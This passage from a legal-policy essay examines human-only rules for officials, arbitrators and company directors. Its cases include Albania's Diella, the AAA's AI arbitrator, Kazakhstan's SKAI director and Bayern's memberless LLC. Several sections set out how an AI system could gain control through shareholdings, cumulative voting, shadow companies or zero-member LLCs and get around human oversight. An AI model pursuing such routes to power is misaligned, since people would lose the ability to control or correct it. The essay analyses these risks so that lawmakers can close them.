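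The conditions also leave open how much an official has to do. A procurement officer might receive Diella's ranking of ten bids each morning, spend a minute on it and sign. This satisfies the rule against transferring power, because the officer still holds it and answers for the result, and it provides some human oversight. But if the officer accepts every ranking, Diella in effect picks the winners. To prevent this, a law would have to require something specific, such as written reasons from the officer or an independent review of a sample of awards. The judgment calls for a legal framework but does not specify what it should contain.

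European law may eventually supply part of that framework. Albania hopes to join the European Union by 2030 and has promised to align its laws with the EU's, but the EU's AI Act does not yet bind it. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes decisions on public benefits, for example, but does not name procurement. DW therefore overstates the law when it reports that the Act classes systems like Diella as high-risk and requires a human to review and approve their output.

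### What Diella has decided so far

Diella has a record of routine work on the e-Albania portal, where it helps people find services and obtain official documents. According to the Council of Ministers' website, as reproduced by Java News, Diella had logged 972,000 interactions by September 2025, and 36,000 recently issued documents carried its digital seal. Sealing such documents is a very different task from choosing between rival bids for a motorway.

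There is no public evidence that Diella has awarded a contract or rejected a bid. DW found in October 2025 that it was still answering simple questions on the portal, with no evidence of a real decision-making role. Besmir Semanaj, an information technology specialist, told DW that it was "just a chatbot, not an autonomous system". The court's judgment describes Diella as a tool for processing data faster in tenders and preventing unlawful acts there, but does not identify any tender in which officials used it. Diella also has no vote, unlike SKAI, an AI system that has been given one on the board of a Kazakh state fund.

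DW reported that the Albanian government had released no details of Diella's training data, its code or the people who supervise it. The reports of the judgment mention no order to publish any. This weakens the court's conditions in practice, because outsiders cannot tell whether anyone oversees the system or has tampered with it.

The secrecy matters most for Rama's main argument, that software would end corruption in tenders because it cannot be bribed. Kayser-Bril, head of journalism at AlgorithmWatch, which studies automated decisions, replies that the people who control the software may still take bribes. Rigging a tender normally requires an agreement between an official and a firm, which is risky because either may talk. If outsiders cannot audit the system, someone with access could favour a bidder by changing the code or adding misleading examples to the training data, and might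 leave no trace. Kayser-Bril offers no evidence that this has happened in Albania. If it did, the human-only rule for ministers would not help, because a human would be making the corrupt decision and using the machine as cover.

The decrees also affect how power is divided between humans. They placed Diella under the prime minister rather than the minister of finance or the minister of infrastructure. If those ministries had to accept Diella's rankings, control over their contracts would shift towards Rama's office, even though every official involved would still be human. The court's statement that a tool cannot transfer public powers should rule out doing this openly. It would be much harder to prove that ministers had become used to agreeing with the rankings.

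A firm that lost a tender might succeed where the deputies failed, because it would have an interest of its own and could challenge a particular award on the ground that no competent official had really made the decision. The court's statements on AI would support that argument, but the firm would need internal records to show how the official had used Diella. Anila Bisha, the actor whose face and voice the avatar uses, has already sued and says she never consented to its use as a virtual minister (Shehu, 2026, *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania*). Her claim might force the government to change how Diella looks and sounds, but it would not affect what the system does in tenders.

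Changing the constitution to admit a machine to the cabinet would take two thirds of all deputies, or 94 of 140. The Socialists have 83, so they could not do it alone, but they can give AI more influence over legislation without an amendment. In October 2025 Rama announced that Diella was "pregnant" with 83 digital children, meaning an AI assistant for each Socialist deputy (McCarthy Tétrault 2025). If these deputies came to rely on assistants that all ran on the same model, errors or biases in that model could affect how most of parliament voted, even though elected humans would still cast every vote.

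## Judges and arbitrators: rules that the decision-maker be human

Few constitutions expressly require a judge to be human. The US Constitution sets minimum ages for presidents and members of Congress but no qualifications for federal judges. It does require an oath, and federal judges swear to "do equal right to the poor and to the rich". An oath only constrains someone who would suffer for breaking it, so a program that printed those words would not be bound by them. State rules are often more specific. California's judges need ten years' experience as lawyers or judges, which excludes machines as long as the bar admits only people.

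Fair-trial guarantees support a requirement for human judges less directly. Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights requires an "independent and impartial tribunal established by law" but does not mention humans. A machine that decided cases without legislation would fail the last condition. If a parliament authorised it by statute, a defendant would have to argue that a machine cannot be independent or impartial.

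The EU's AI Act is more explicit. According to recital 61, AI may support judges but not replace them, and the final decision "must remain a human-driven activity". A recital explains a law but is not binding by itself. The binding part of the Act classifies AI systems that help judges interpret facts and apply the law as high-risk, which brings duties such as human oversight. The same rules apply to similar systems in private dispute resolution.

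Other jurisdictions have issued guidance or narrower laws. The Canadian Judicial Council's guidelines forbid judges from delegating decisions to any computer program, according to Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026). A 2025 Virginia statute requires the responsible official to make decisions on pre-trial release, sentencing and parole, with a human involved in each one. The statute rules out automatic sentencing, but a judge could still adopt the software's recommendation every time.

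In ruling T-323 of 2024, Colombia's Constitutional Court considered how much a judge may rely on a chatbot. A judge in Cartagena had ruled for an autistic child in a dispute with a health insurer and included answers from ChatGPT in his judgment. The court found no violation of due process because he had reached and justified his decision before consulting the chatbot, though an outsider can rarely check whether a judge worked in that order. It held that AI may not replace a judge's own reasoning and ordered the judiciary's administrative body to issue guidelines.

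### The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator

People can avoid the courts, and the rules on who may be a judge, by agreeing to arbitration. They choose an arbitrator, often through a contract signed long before any dispute. The arbitrator's decision, called an award, binds them. If the loser refuses to pay, the winner can ask a court to enforce the award.

In France, Article 1450 of the Code of Civil Procedure allows only a natural person to act as arbitrator. An organisation named in the contract may only administer the case. But the article is one of the Code's rules on domestic arbitration and is not listed among those that also apply to international cases, so it may not directly bind an international tribunal sitting in Paris.

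The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a non-profit, received 580,000 cases in 2025. In November that year, it launched what it calls an AI arbitrator. According to the AAA's *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025), the tool was at first available only for two-party construction disputes that needed no witnesses. The AAA has since added commercial disputes of the same kind. Both parties must agree to use the tool; otherwise, the case follows the AAA's ordinary procedure.

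The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* and the National Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (2026) describe the steps from filing to award.

1. The claimant uploads its arguments, exhibits and legal authorities, and the respondent answers. The AI summarises these submissions and the parties correct any mistakes.
2. The system produces a checklist of possible conflicts of interest. The AAA assigns a human arbitrator, to whom either party may object.
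3. The AI writes a summary of the whole case, including the main issues and a timeline, and the parties comment on it.
4. The arbitrator reviews the summary and the comments, and edits the AI's account of the issues.
5. The AI analyses each issue and the arbitrator gives feedback.
6. The AI drafts an award. The arbitrator revises it as needed, then issues it.

The human arbitrator is legally responsible for the result. The American Arbitration Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* states that every award is the arbitrator's own and that the arbitrator must find and correct the AI's errors. But the AI produces the first analysis of every issue and proposes who should win, which is most of the work that normally leads to a decision. An AAA official told Mayer Brown (2025) that the system "is designed to replicate a human judgment".

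The parties never see the AI's analysis or draft award, so they cannot tell whether the arbitrator rewrote the draft or signed it after a quick read. It would help to know how often arbitrators change the winner or the sum the AI proposed. A substantial rate would show that human review affects results, but a rate near zero could mean either that the drafts are very good or that the arbitrators hardly check them.

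Few parties seem to have used the tool. It had produced no awards by March 2026, partly because both sides must agree to use it, according to Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026). The AAA's own description of the tool still does not include the number of cases.

### The case for AI adjudication

The AAA advertises cost savings of 35–45% and a 20–25% faster result. The savings matter most in small disputes. Arbitration is often too expensive for the low-value, document-heavy claims that are common in construction (Law360, 2025). Suppose a subcontractor is owed $20,000 and arbitration would cost it $15,000, which it could not recover. Even if it wins the full amount, it keeps only $5,000, so it may not bring the claim. If the cost falls by 35% to $9,750, it keeps $10,250.

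The evidence for these savings is thin. The AAA published similar figures in October 2025, before the launch, and attributed them to early testing. It also told Bloomberg Government (*Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution*, 2026) that the tool could cut a case from 60–75 days to 30–45. Comparing low end with low end and high end with high end gives a reduction of 40–50%, about twice what the AAA advertises.

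Human review also limits the savings from AI. In a comment published by ACR-GNY (2025), a New York association for dispute resolution, Richard Ziegler argued that unreliable AI output needs such thorough checking that little of the saving may remain. An arbitrator who reads every exhibit and tests every step of the AI's draft does much of the work of an ordinary case. Skimming the draft saves the parties more money but gives them less human judgement, and that trade-off would remain even if more accurate models weakened the objection about errors.

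Supporters also expect more consistent decisions, since the same system would apply the same reasoning to similar facts. The developers trained it on more than 1,500 earlier construction awards. Omer Er, a lawyer interviewed for *International Arbitration Experts Discuss The Use Of An AI Arbitrator* in Mealey's International Arbitration Report, warned that the system could repeat biases in those awards and disfavour arguments that do not appear in them. An individual arbitrator can be biased too, but one system deciding thousands of cases would repeat the same bias in all of them.

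Unlike many human arbitrators, the tool lets the parties correct its summary of their arguments before anyone decides the case. This is an advantage, because people who lose in court often complain that the judge misunderstood them. But a correct summary doesn't help much when the case depends on whether a witness is lying. Dechert's *Arbitration* (2026) reports that the AAA itself considers the tool unsuitable for disputes with live witnesses or complex facts.

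### Two challenges to awards over the use of AI

In *LaPaglia v. Valve*, a customer of Valve, which runs the Steam video-game store, asked a US court to annul an arbitration award, arguing that the arbitrator had let ChatGPT do his job. The arbitrator had rejected all of LaPaglia's antitrust and warranty claims in an ordinary American Arbitration Association case. He issued the 29-page award 15 days after the final briefs, over the Christmas holidays, according to SVAMC's *US Court Considered whether to Vacate an Award*. Esports Legal News (2025) adds that he was due to leave on holiday that day.

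LaPaglia said that during a break in the proceedings the arbitrator had mentioned using AI tools. The petition also cited statements in the award that neither side had put in evidence, including a claim that the children's game Roblox had added horror elements. A law clerk working for LaPaglia's counsel asked ChatGPT whether a human or an AI had written the Roblox passage, and the response was that it looked AI-generated. This is very weak evidence, because chatbots cannot reliably recognise machine-written text.

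In a reply quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Iffy Claim That Arbitrator "Outsourc[ed] His Adjudicative Role to Artificial Intelligence" Dismissed* (2025), Valve called the ChatGPT answer the only purported evidence. It added that an arbitrator had recently sanctioned LaPaglia's counsel for submitting AI-fabricated citations.

The federal court dismissed the petition in December 2025 because it lacked jurisdiction. The case raised no question of federal law, and the amount at stake was below the $75,000 minimum for ordinary disputes between citizens of different states. The judge therefore did not decide whether the arbitrator had used AI or whether doing so would have been improper. Many of the small disputes for which the AAA designed its tool could also fall outside federal jurisdiction, although a losing party might still be able to go to a state court.

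A Canadian challenge succeeded four months later. In *ARIHQ v. Santé Québec*, a clinic claimed 1,225,000 Canadian dollars from a health authority in Quebec, and the sole arbitrator dismissed the claim because the clinic had missed a deadline. None of the legal sources he cited existed, including a scholarly article, three court decisions and an earlier award. The Quebec Superior Court annulled the award on 22 April 2026 and told the parties to appoint a new arbitrator. Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec* describes the award as apparently the first AI-drafted one that a state court has set aside.

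The court did not forbid arbitrators to use AI. It compared AI tools to law clerks, who may help with research while the arbitrator remains responsible for the reasoning and the decision. It said an award could remain valid if AI had played only a minor part. But in this case the invented sources were the only legal authorities supporting the award, and the court concluded that the arbitrator had delegated his decision.

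The arbitrator disputes this. He told Global Arbitration Review that he wrote the award himself and then asked a legal AI tool to add supporting authorities, which he did not check. The judge in Cartagena had also consulted a chatbot after reaching his decision, but his ruling stood because it rested on sound legal reasons of his own. The Quebec award had no genuine authority left without the AI's contribution, so the court had little reason to believe that a human had worked out the law.

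Both challengers relied on mistakes to show that AI had been used. The Quebec court did not require expert evidence because non-existent cases are easy to recognise. An arbitrator who adopts an AI-generated draft with accurate facts and genuine citations may delegate just as much without leaving any sign of it. As AI improves, losing parties will find it harder to prove delegation unless arbitrators have to keep records of how they used AI.

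### Whether courts must enforce an award with no human author

A human had signed the award in both cases. Courts would face a different question if the parties had agreed to have no human arbitrator. Suppose a builder and a supplier agree in their contract that a named AI system will decide any dispute and that its decision will be final. The system orders the supplier to pay $200,000, the supplier refuses, and the builder asks a US court to enforce the decision.

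The builder would rely on the Federal Arbitration Act of 1925, under which courts enforce arbitration agreements and awards according to their terms. Courts can annul an award only on narrow grounds, such as bias, misconduct or an arbitrator exceeding his powers. David Horton, a law professor, told Bloomberg Government that they generally cannot examine an arbitrator's reasoning. The supplier would struggle to argue that the system exceeded its powers by deciding the case, because the contract gave it that task. LaPaglia had a better argument on this point, since his agreement with Valve called for "a neutral arbitrator" and he could say he expected a human.

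The supplier would reply that this was never an arbitration. The legislators who passed the Act in 1925 assumed that arbitrators were people, and grounds for overturning an award, such as misconduct, make most sense when applied to people. Amy Schmitz, another law professor interviewed by Bloomberg Government, questions whether the Act would cover an award that no human had approved. The Act does not define arbitration clearly, so a court could rule for either side.

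Even if the supplier won this argument, the builder might get the money. Contracts often tie a price to a published index or to an independent valuer's figure, and courts generally hold the parties to that price. The builder could sue for breach of contract and argue that the AI's figure is binding in the same way. A human judge would then decide whether the contract was valid, but might never decide who was right about the building work.

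French law gives the supplier stronger protection. If a party shows that AI effectively replaced the arbitrator, a court can annul the award, even if a human signed it, because the tribunal did not comply with its mandate. In England, the losing party must usually show that a serious irregularity caused it "substantial injustice", meaning that the tribunal might well have decided differently without the irregularity. Mayer Brown suggests that a challenge over invented citations could fail if the outcome would have been the same without them. By the same reasoning, an English court might uphold an award that an AI had in effect decided, provided the result was sound.

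These differences matter when the losing party's assets are abroad. Most countries have joined the New York Convention of 1958, under which their courts enforce foreign awards but may refuse if an award violates local public policy or the tribunal was not properly constituted. An AI arbitrator's award could therefore be valid in the country where it was made but unenforceable in one that requires a human arbitrator.

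### California's ban on delegation

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 574 on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Arbitrators may not delegate "any part of their decision-making process" to a generative AI tool, or rely on AI-generated information from outside the record without first telling the parties, according to Mayer Brown's *California Becomes First US State To Legislate Limits On AI Use* (2026). The state's Judicial Council must also publicly revisit its standard on judges' use of generative AI, according to the official digest reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026).

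It is unclear whether the AAA's tool will be lawful in California. Reed Smith (2026) concluded that an earlier version of the bill would have kept it out of arbitrations based there. The AI analyses every issue and drafts the award, which looks like part of the decision-making process. The AAA could answer that a draft is only assistance, since the arbitrator can reject it. According to WilmerHale's *California Adopts Law To Impose New Guardrails On Attorneys And Arbitrators* (2026), the law leaves the line between assistance and delegation unresolved.

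The wording has two other weaknesses. It applies only to generative AI, meaning systems that produce content such as text or images, so it might not cover a program that only calculated each side's chance of winning. It also forbids an arbitrator to delegate, but if two companies named an AI system as the arbitrator, no human would have delegated anything. The bill's author wanted people to make these decisions, and a court might read the law with that aim in mind, but Article 1450 avoids the problem by requiring the arbitrator to be a natural person.

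Federal law may be a bigger threat to the ban. The US Supreme Court does not allow states to interfere with the "fundamental attributes of arbitration", and Horton thinks a categorical state ban on AI could conflict with this rule. The Daily Journal's *California tests its authority to regulate AI use in arbitration* (2026) reported that a legislative analysis had already questioned California's power to bind arbitrators in this way. A company that wanted machine arbitration could therefore challenge the law in court without having to persuade Californian voters or legislators to repeal it.

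### Whether cases would leave the courts

If courts came to reliably enforce AI arbitrators' awards, companies would have good reason to use AI arbitrators, especially for large numbers of small claims. Disputes would then move from courts that must have human judges to private bodies that don't need human arbitrators. This is one way a human-only rule can fail, since the courts would still have human judges but those judges would hear fewer disputes.

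A private arbitrator cannot send anyone to prison, decide on bail or strike down a statute, so those cases must stay in court. The disputes most likely to move from courts to private arbitration are about contracts, including many that involve ordinary people. The AAA expects its tool to expand eventually into consumer and employment law, according to Bloomberg Government. Both parties must currently opt in, but they can do so in advance through the contract. If employers and online shops were allowed to put that consent into their standard terms, an employee or customer could accept an AI arbitrator without noticing.

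Quinn Emanuel raises the possibility that parties will begin to specify a human arbitrator in their contracts. A large company could insist on such a clause, but a customer who has to accept the standard terms usually could not. If both parties are companies run by AI systems, they may not want a human to decide.

Some disputes may end without an award. In March 2026 the American Arbitration Association (2026) announced a Resolution Simulator, which gives one party a non-binding prediction of how an arbitrator would decide its case. If both sides obtain similar predictions, they may settle for the predicted sum. No human judge or arbitrator then considers the dispute, and a rule like Article 1450 does not apply because nobody has acted as arbitrator.

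Human courts still have considerable control over arbitration awards, because a winner whose opponent refuses to pay needs a court order to seize property. Congress could amend the Federal Arbitration Act so that courts enforce only awards made by a human arbitrator. But this would have little effect on a platform that already holds the parties' money. An online marketplace, for example, can hold a buyer's payment until an AI system decides whether the goods were faulty, then pay the winner automatically. The loser would have to sue to get the money back, and hardly anyone would do that over a $50 purchase.

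## Company boards: Kazakhstan's AI director and the natural-person rule

Samruk-Kazyna, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, has an AI system on its board of directors, although Kazakh law allows only humans to be directors. The fund holds the state's stakes in many of the country's largest oil, mining, railway, telecoms and power companies. The government, the fund's sole shareholder, elected the system, called SKAI, to the board on 26 September 2025. Six days later the fund presented SKAI to the president as a "digital independent member" with voting rights, according to Samruk-Kazyna's *First in the Region* (2025).

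SKAI is based on Alem LLM, a Kazakh language model, and runs on a supercomputer belonging to one of the fund's own companies. The fund gave it the relevant laws, internal rules and all the board's documents since the fund was founded in 2008. It first took part in a meeting in October 2025, which the prime minister chaired. According to the prime minister's *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2025), SKAI reported that the fund's purchases from domestic producers had grown by 75% in a year, a figure that a human analyst could also have supplied. Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors and its Committees* states that SKAI had taken part in six of the seven meetings held between its election and the end of 2025, and attributes directors' absences to "objective reasons".

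Each director has one vote, and a simple majority of those taking part decides. The stock exchange also counts SKAI as a director. KASE's *Composition of SWF Samruk-Kazyna's Board of Directors changed* (2026) lists "eight people" on the board, seven humans and SKAI. When the board had six human members, SKAI could have broken a three-to-three tie among them. With seven, it could turn a four-to-three approval into a tie by voting against. The chairman could then break the tie if the fund's charter gave him a casting vote.

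Nothing suggests that SKAI's vote has ever changed a board decision. In January 2026 the fund's managing director for digitalisation said that SKAI prepares an opinion on each question and votes accordingly, and that it had voted in favour on practically all of them, as had the other directors (BAQ.KZ, *SKAI в "Самрук-Казына"*, 2026). A system trained on the board's past decisions might tend to agree with the board, but human directors often vote unanimously too.

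### Whether SKAI can be a director

Article 54(1) of Kazakhstan's company law, *On joint stock companies* (2003), allows only an individual to be a director. The Samruk-Kazyna fund replied to critics that it has its own law, under which its board consists of a chairman and members elected by the sole shareholder. In *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors*, the lawyer Ospanov (2025) finds this unconvincing because the fund's law determines who elects the directors but not who is eligible, and the general company law applies wherever the fund's own law has no rule. If the power to elect directors removed every condition on eligibility, the government could also elect a company as a director, which the general company law does not allow.

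The financial regulator agrees with Ospanov. QAMS, an association of minority shareholders, asked the regulator about SKAI and published the answer in January 2026. The regulator wrote that Article 54(1) is mandatory for every joint-stock company, including state-owned ones. It added that an independent director must be a natural person with professional judgement and personal responsibility, according to TASS's *В Казахстане сочли незаконным прецедент с назначением ИИ управленцем АО*.

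SKAI stayed on the board after the letter. Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors* web page still listed it in late August 2026, and there is no sign that parliament has changed Article 54 to admit it. However, the fund now describes SKAI's position more modestly. It told the stock exchange in 2025 that SKAI was an independent director, but its annual report lists SKAI as an ordinary member. A draft prospectus for the state railway company, HKEXnews' *SAMRUK-KAZYNA AS SHAREHOLDER*, calls it "an additional member on a pilot basis", although Article 54 makes no exception for pilot schemes.

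### Who could challenge SKAI's votes

Under Article 58, a director can challenge a board decision in court if the board broke the required procedure and the director either missed the meeting or voted against the decision. A shareholder can challenge a decision that broke the law and harmed the rights or legitimate interests of the company or of that shareholder.

Neither kind of challenge is likely at Samruk-Kazyna. Its only shareholder is the government, which put SKAI on the board and can dismiss any director who objects. QAMS represents minority shareholders, and the fund has none. QAMS has asked the Prosecutor General to assess the appointment, but no answer appears to be public. The Albanian deputies who challenged Diella had a similar difficulty, though in Kazakhstan an official body has at least said that the appointment breaks the law.

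If someone with standing sued, the simplest remedy would be to recount without SKAI's vote. This would change nothing if the humans had voted unanimously. The quorum could matter more, because at least half the directors must take part for a decision to be valid. If three humans and SKAI take part in a meeting of the eight-member board, they meet the quorum of four. But if SKAI is not a director, the board has seven members and still needs four of them, so the three humans cannot decide anything. In 2025 five human directors took part in all 21 of the fund's meetings, so this problem is theoretical so far.

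Ospanov sees a greater risk in how SKAI votes. Article 54 also forbids directors to transfer their functions to anyone else. SKAI depends on people to upload its documents, configure it and sign its ballots, which a court might regard as delegation. The question arises most clearly when the board votes by written ballot without meeting, as it did on 16 of 21 occasions in 2025. SKAI took part on six occasions and only five of the 21 were in person, so at least one of its six must have been by ballot, and somebody presumably completed that ballot on its behalf.

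A court could go further and hold that an ineligible director's participation invalidates the whole decision, since that director may have influenced the others. In Britain, by contrast, section 161 of the Companies Act 2006 keeps a person's acts as a director valid even if the appointment is later found to be defective. This protects outsiders who relied on the board, but it is unclear whether the section would cover software, which is not a person.

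SKAI's role on the fund's board matters to outsiders because the board approves bond issues, large borrowings and the purchase or sale of stakes in companies. Ospanov advises investors to get a written promise of compensation in case a court annuls a decision because SKAI took part. If lenders charged more for that risk, the government might have a stronger reason to remove SKAI than the regulator's letter gave it.

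### The rule in other countries

Delaware, where most of the largest American companies are incorporated, has the same rule as Kazakhstan. Section 141(b) of its General Corporation Law requires each director to be a natural person. A Delaware corporation therefore could not lawfully appoint an AI director as Samruk-Kazyna did, even without an express ban like the one proposed in Ohio. But the section applies only to corporations. The manager of a Delaware limited liability company can be another company, so a business can avoid the rule by choosing that legal form.

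In Germany, members of both boards of a large company must be natural persons with full legal capacity. The management board runs the business, and the supervisory board appoints and oversees the managers.

The British rule is much weaker. Section 155 of the Companies Act 2006 requires a company to have at least one director who is a natural person, but the rest may be companies. If a board had one human director and four corporate directors run by AI systems, the corporate directors could outvote the human every time. Parliament passed a general ban on corporate directors in 2015, with room for exceptions, but a decade later the government had not brought it into force.

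Kazakhstan has an exception to the natural-person rule in the Astana International Financial Centre, a business zone with its own company law that lets legal entities serve as directors, according to Ospanov. An AI-run company might sit on a board there, although the AI system itself could not.

An AI system can also attend board meetings without being a director. International Holding Company in Abu Dhabi gave a system called Aiden Insight the position of "AI observer", in which it follows the discussion and offers analysis and recommendations. An observer has no vote, so even the strictest version of the rule allows this. The system could still have as much influence in practice as SKAI, or more if the directors listen to it. Profit.kz's *«Самрук-Казына» планирует получить эффект в $1,3 млрд от внедрения ИИ* reports that Samruk-Kazyna's chief executive has said the fund plans to involve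 AI in 70% of management decisions within two years. AI could be involved in almost all of those decisions without a seat on the board.

### What the rule is for

Legislators wrote the natural-person rule mainly to ensure that someone answers for what a company does, not to limit the power of machines. Kazakh directors must act conscientiously in the interests of the company and its shareholders, treat shareholders fairly and exercise independent judgement. They can be liable for losses they cause through bad faith or inaction. A director who voted against a harmful decision is generally exempt, so each director has a personal reason to oppose such decisions.

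Liability for damages does not by itself explain why directors must be human, since a company can pay damages too, and a rich one can pay more than most people. The argument for human directors is stronger when damages are not a sufficient penalty. A court can send a human director to prison, and under Article 63 a person convicted of certain economic crimes cannot serve as a company officer for five years after the conviction is spent. If a court somehow banned SKAI for five years, the model would lose nothing, and the fund could install it under another name. It would be hard to say whether the ban still applied.

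Requiring a human director also makes it easier to find out who is in charge. Before section 155 took effect in 2008, the only director of a British private company could be a second company, whose only director could be a third. Creditors who followed the chain might never reach a person. Having one human director gives creditors somebody to question, though it does not show who really controls the company.

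Independence is also a problem for an AI director. Under Kazakh law, an independent director must not have worked under the company's officers in the previous three years. The board is supposed to oversee the fund's managers, but SKAI runs on a system that those managers developed and maintain. They could change its opinions by retraining it or choosing which documents it receives. Managers can also pressure a human director, but that director can resign and tell the press why.

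These purposes justify excluding SKAI, but they do not require that humans choose the directors. A human director who follows a machine's instructions can still be sued, banned or jailed.

### How an AI-controlled shareholder would choose the board

Shareholders elect directors, normally with one vote per share. The natural-person rule restricts whom they can elect but does not limit a rich shareholder's influence.

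Suppose a company has 100 voting shares and five board seats. An AI system runs a second company that owns 60 of the shares, and human investors own the other 40. Under Delaware's default rules, the AI-run company can cast 60 votes for each of its five candidates, while the human investors can cast 40 for each of theirs, so the AI-run company wins every seat. This is true whether or not the AI-run company has human owners.

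Kazakhstan uses cumulative voting, which gives minority shareholders a better chance of winning seats. Each share carries as many votes as there are seats, and a shareholder may concentrate them on a few candidates. The AI-controlled holder has 60 × 5 = 300 votes and the humans have 200. If the humans give 100 votes to each of two candidates, both win seats. To block either one, the holder would need four candidates with more votes, but 300 votes split four ways gives each only 75. The holder can therefore win at most three seats.

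| Voting method | Seats chosen by the AI-controlled holder | Seats chosen by human investors |
|---|---|---|
| Separate vote for each seat | 5 | 0 |
| Cumulative voting | 3 | 2 |

All five directors are human in both cases, so the company complies with the natural-person rule. But most board decisions need only three of the five votes. The humans' two directors can ask questions, see documents and record their objections, but the other three can outvote them by voting together.

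The humans might lose even those two seats, because Article 55 of the Kazakh law lets the shareholders' meeting dismiss individual directors early. If a simple majority is enough, the holder could dismiss one of the humans' two directors and fill the vacancy. With only one seat to fill, each share carries one vote and the holder wins by 60 to 40. It could then replace the other director in the same way. Article 55 lacks the safeguard that Delaware gives companies with cumulative voting, where shareholders cannot dismiss a single director without cause if the votes against dismissal would have been enough to elect that director.

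The holder might not need 60%, because many small investors never vote. If the AI-controlled company owned 34 of 100 shares and the owners of the other 66 cast only half their votes, it would win 34 to 33.

Samruk-Kazyna is an ordinary example of this kind of control. It wholly owns the state railway company, which plans to sell shares in Hong Kong. According to the draft prospectus, other shareholders will then be able to vote on directors, but the fund will keep a majority and still control the outcome. Under the general company law, a company's board decides how the company votes in any firm in which it owns at least 10%. Unless the fund's own law or charter gives that decision to someone else, SKAI has one of the eight votes on who the railway's directors will be, even though Article 54 requires those directors to be human.

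German law limits shareholders' power in large companies by letting employees elect part of the supervisory board. Employees elect half of the board in companies with more than 2,000 employees in Germany, although the chairman, whom the shareholders' side can choose, breaks ties. The AI-controlled shareholder would therefore have to share the board with people it did not select. The employees' share of seats falls to a third in smaller companies and generally disappears at 500 employees or fewer, so a shareholder that replaced most of the workforce with software could also remove the employees' seats without a change in the law.

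### What directors' duties would still prevent

Once elected, directors owe their duties to the company, not only to the shareholder who chose them. Suppose the AI-controlled holder wants the company to sell it a factory worth $100 million for $50 million. The company would lose $50 million, and the holder would bear 60% of that loss, or $30 million, through its shares. But the holder would also gain $50 million as the buyer, for a net gain of $20 million. The human investors would bear the other $20 million of the company's loss.

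The three directors the holder chose could not lawfully approve this sale. Kazakh law requires directors to declare any interest in a transaction and abstain from voting on it, so the two directors the humans elected might have to decide. If the board sold the factory anyway, shareholders with at least 5% of the votes could have the company sue the directors responsible. In Delaware, the minority could also sue the controlling shareholder, which owes duties of its own.

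Human investors with 40% have some further protection in Britain and Germany, where changing a company's constitution generally takes three quarters of the votes cast. They could block such changes but not prevent the holder from running the business.

Directors' duties protect investors against theft and unfair treatment, but do much less to protect human influence. The same three directors could replace 3,000 workers with AI systems, buy computing power from the holder at the market price, and reinvest all the profits in data centres. Under Article 63, directors are not liable for a business decision if they were properly informed and reasonably believed it would benefit the company. The human investors might even be pleased, since their shares could rise in value while people lost their jobs and their say over the business. If the holder owned all the shares, there would be no human investors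 to sue, even over the factory.

Directors must also use their own judgement, and one who approved every instruction from the AI system without reading it would probably breach that duty. Such a breach would be as hard to prove as an arbitrator's reliance on a chatbot, because the minutes record how directors voted but not how they reached their decisions. If a director refused an instruction, shareholders could replace them at the next meeting with another person willing to cooperate.

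Under British law, the general duties of directors can also apply to a "shadow director", a person who is not on the board but whose instructions the directors are accustomed to follow. An AI system is not a person in law, but the company through which it holds its shares is. However, section 251 of the Companies Act largely exempts a parent company that instructs its subsidiary's directors. A company with 60% of the votes is a parent company, so the AI-controlled company would escape most of these duties.

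A stronger rule would have to limit votes as well as the choice of directors. Kazakh law already allows legislation to cap the number of votes one shareholder can cast. With a cap of 10%, the AI-controlled holder would lose its majority unless it split its 60 shares among six companies, much as the owner of one house in Fenwick Island could register many voters. Legislators could count companies together if they act under an agreement, as Kazakh law does when it defines a major shareholder. But six companies run by copies of the same AI model might vote identically without an agreement. The cap would then have to apply to everyone who uses the same model, which could include human investors who only take its advice.

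## Companies without human owners: Argentina's bill and the memberless company

When an AI system holds shares through a company, people usually own that company and can replace the software. Lawyers have argued since 2014 about whether a company could continue without any human owner. In June 2026 Argentina's president, Javier Milei, announced a law for "non-human corporations" that seemed to settle the question there. His government's bill requires more human involvement than he suggested, but it does not require any of a company's owners to be human.

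### The company whose last member leaves

Shawn Bayern, an American law professor, first made the argument in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014) and developed it in *The Implications of Modern Business-Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* (2015). The argument concerns the limited liability company. Its owners, called members in American law, set the company's rules in a contract called an operating agreement. Bayern's method has four steps.

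1. A person forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. She adopts an operating agreement under which the company does whatever a particular software system decides.
3. She transfers money to the company, and perhaps the software too.
4. She withdraws as a member.

The company still owns its property and can make contracts and sue. If the agreement remains in force, the company must keep following the software. The software can then use private-law rights by controlling a legal person, without ever becoming one itself.

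Bayern relied mainly on the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, a 2006 model law that around twenty US states have adopted in some version. Under the Act, an LLC needs a member when it is formed, but members may withdraw at any time. The company dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members, so it can evidently exist without any for that long. Bayern argued that the operating agreement could remove this limit. The Act lists the rules that an agreement may not change, and the 90-day rule is not among them.

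Matthew Scherer, a lawyer, replied in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018) that courts would not accept this reading of the statutes. The Act gives his argument good support. It defines an operating agreement as an agreement of the members, so it is doubtful that one survives when no members are left. It also lets the last member name a successor within the 90 days, which suggests that the period is meant to let a company find a new owner, for example after a death. Delaware's LLC law is even less favorable to Bayern's argument, because it dissolves a company without members unless a new member joins within 90 days or another period set in the agreement.

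No court appears to have decided the question, and a founder could avoid it by forming two LLCs, making each the only member of the other, and withdrawing from both. Each company would then have a member, so the 90-day rule would never apply, although no human would own either.

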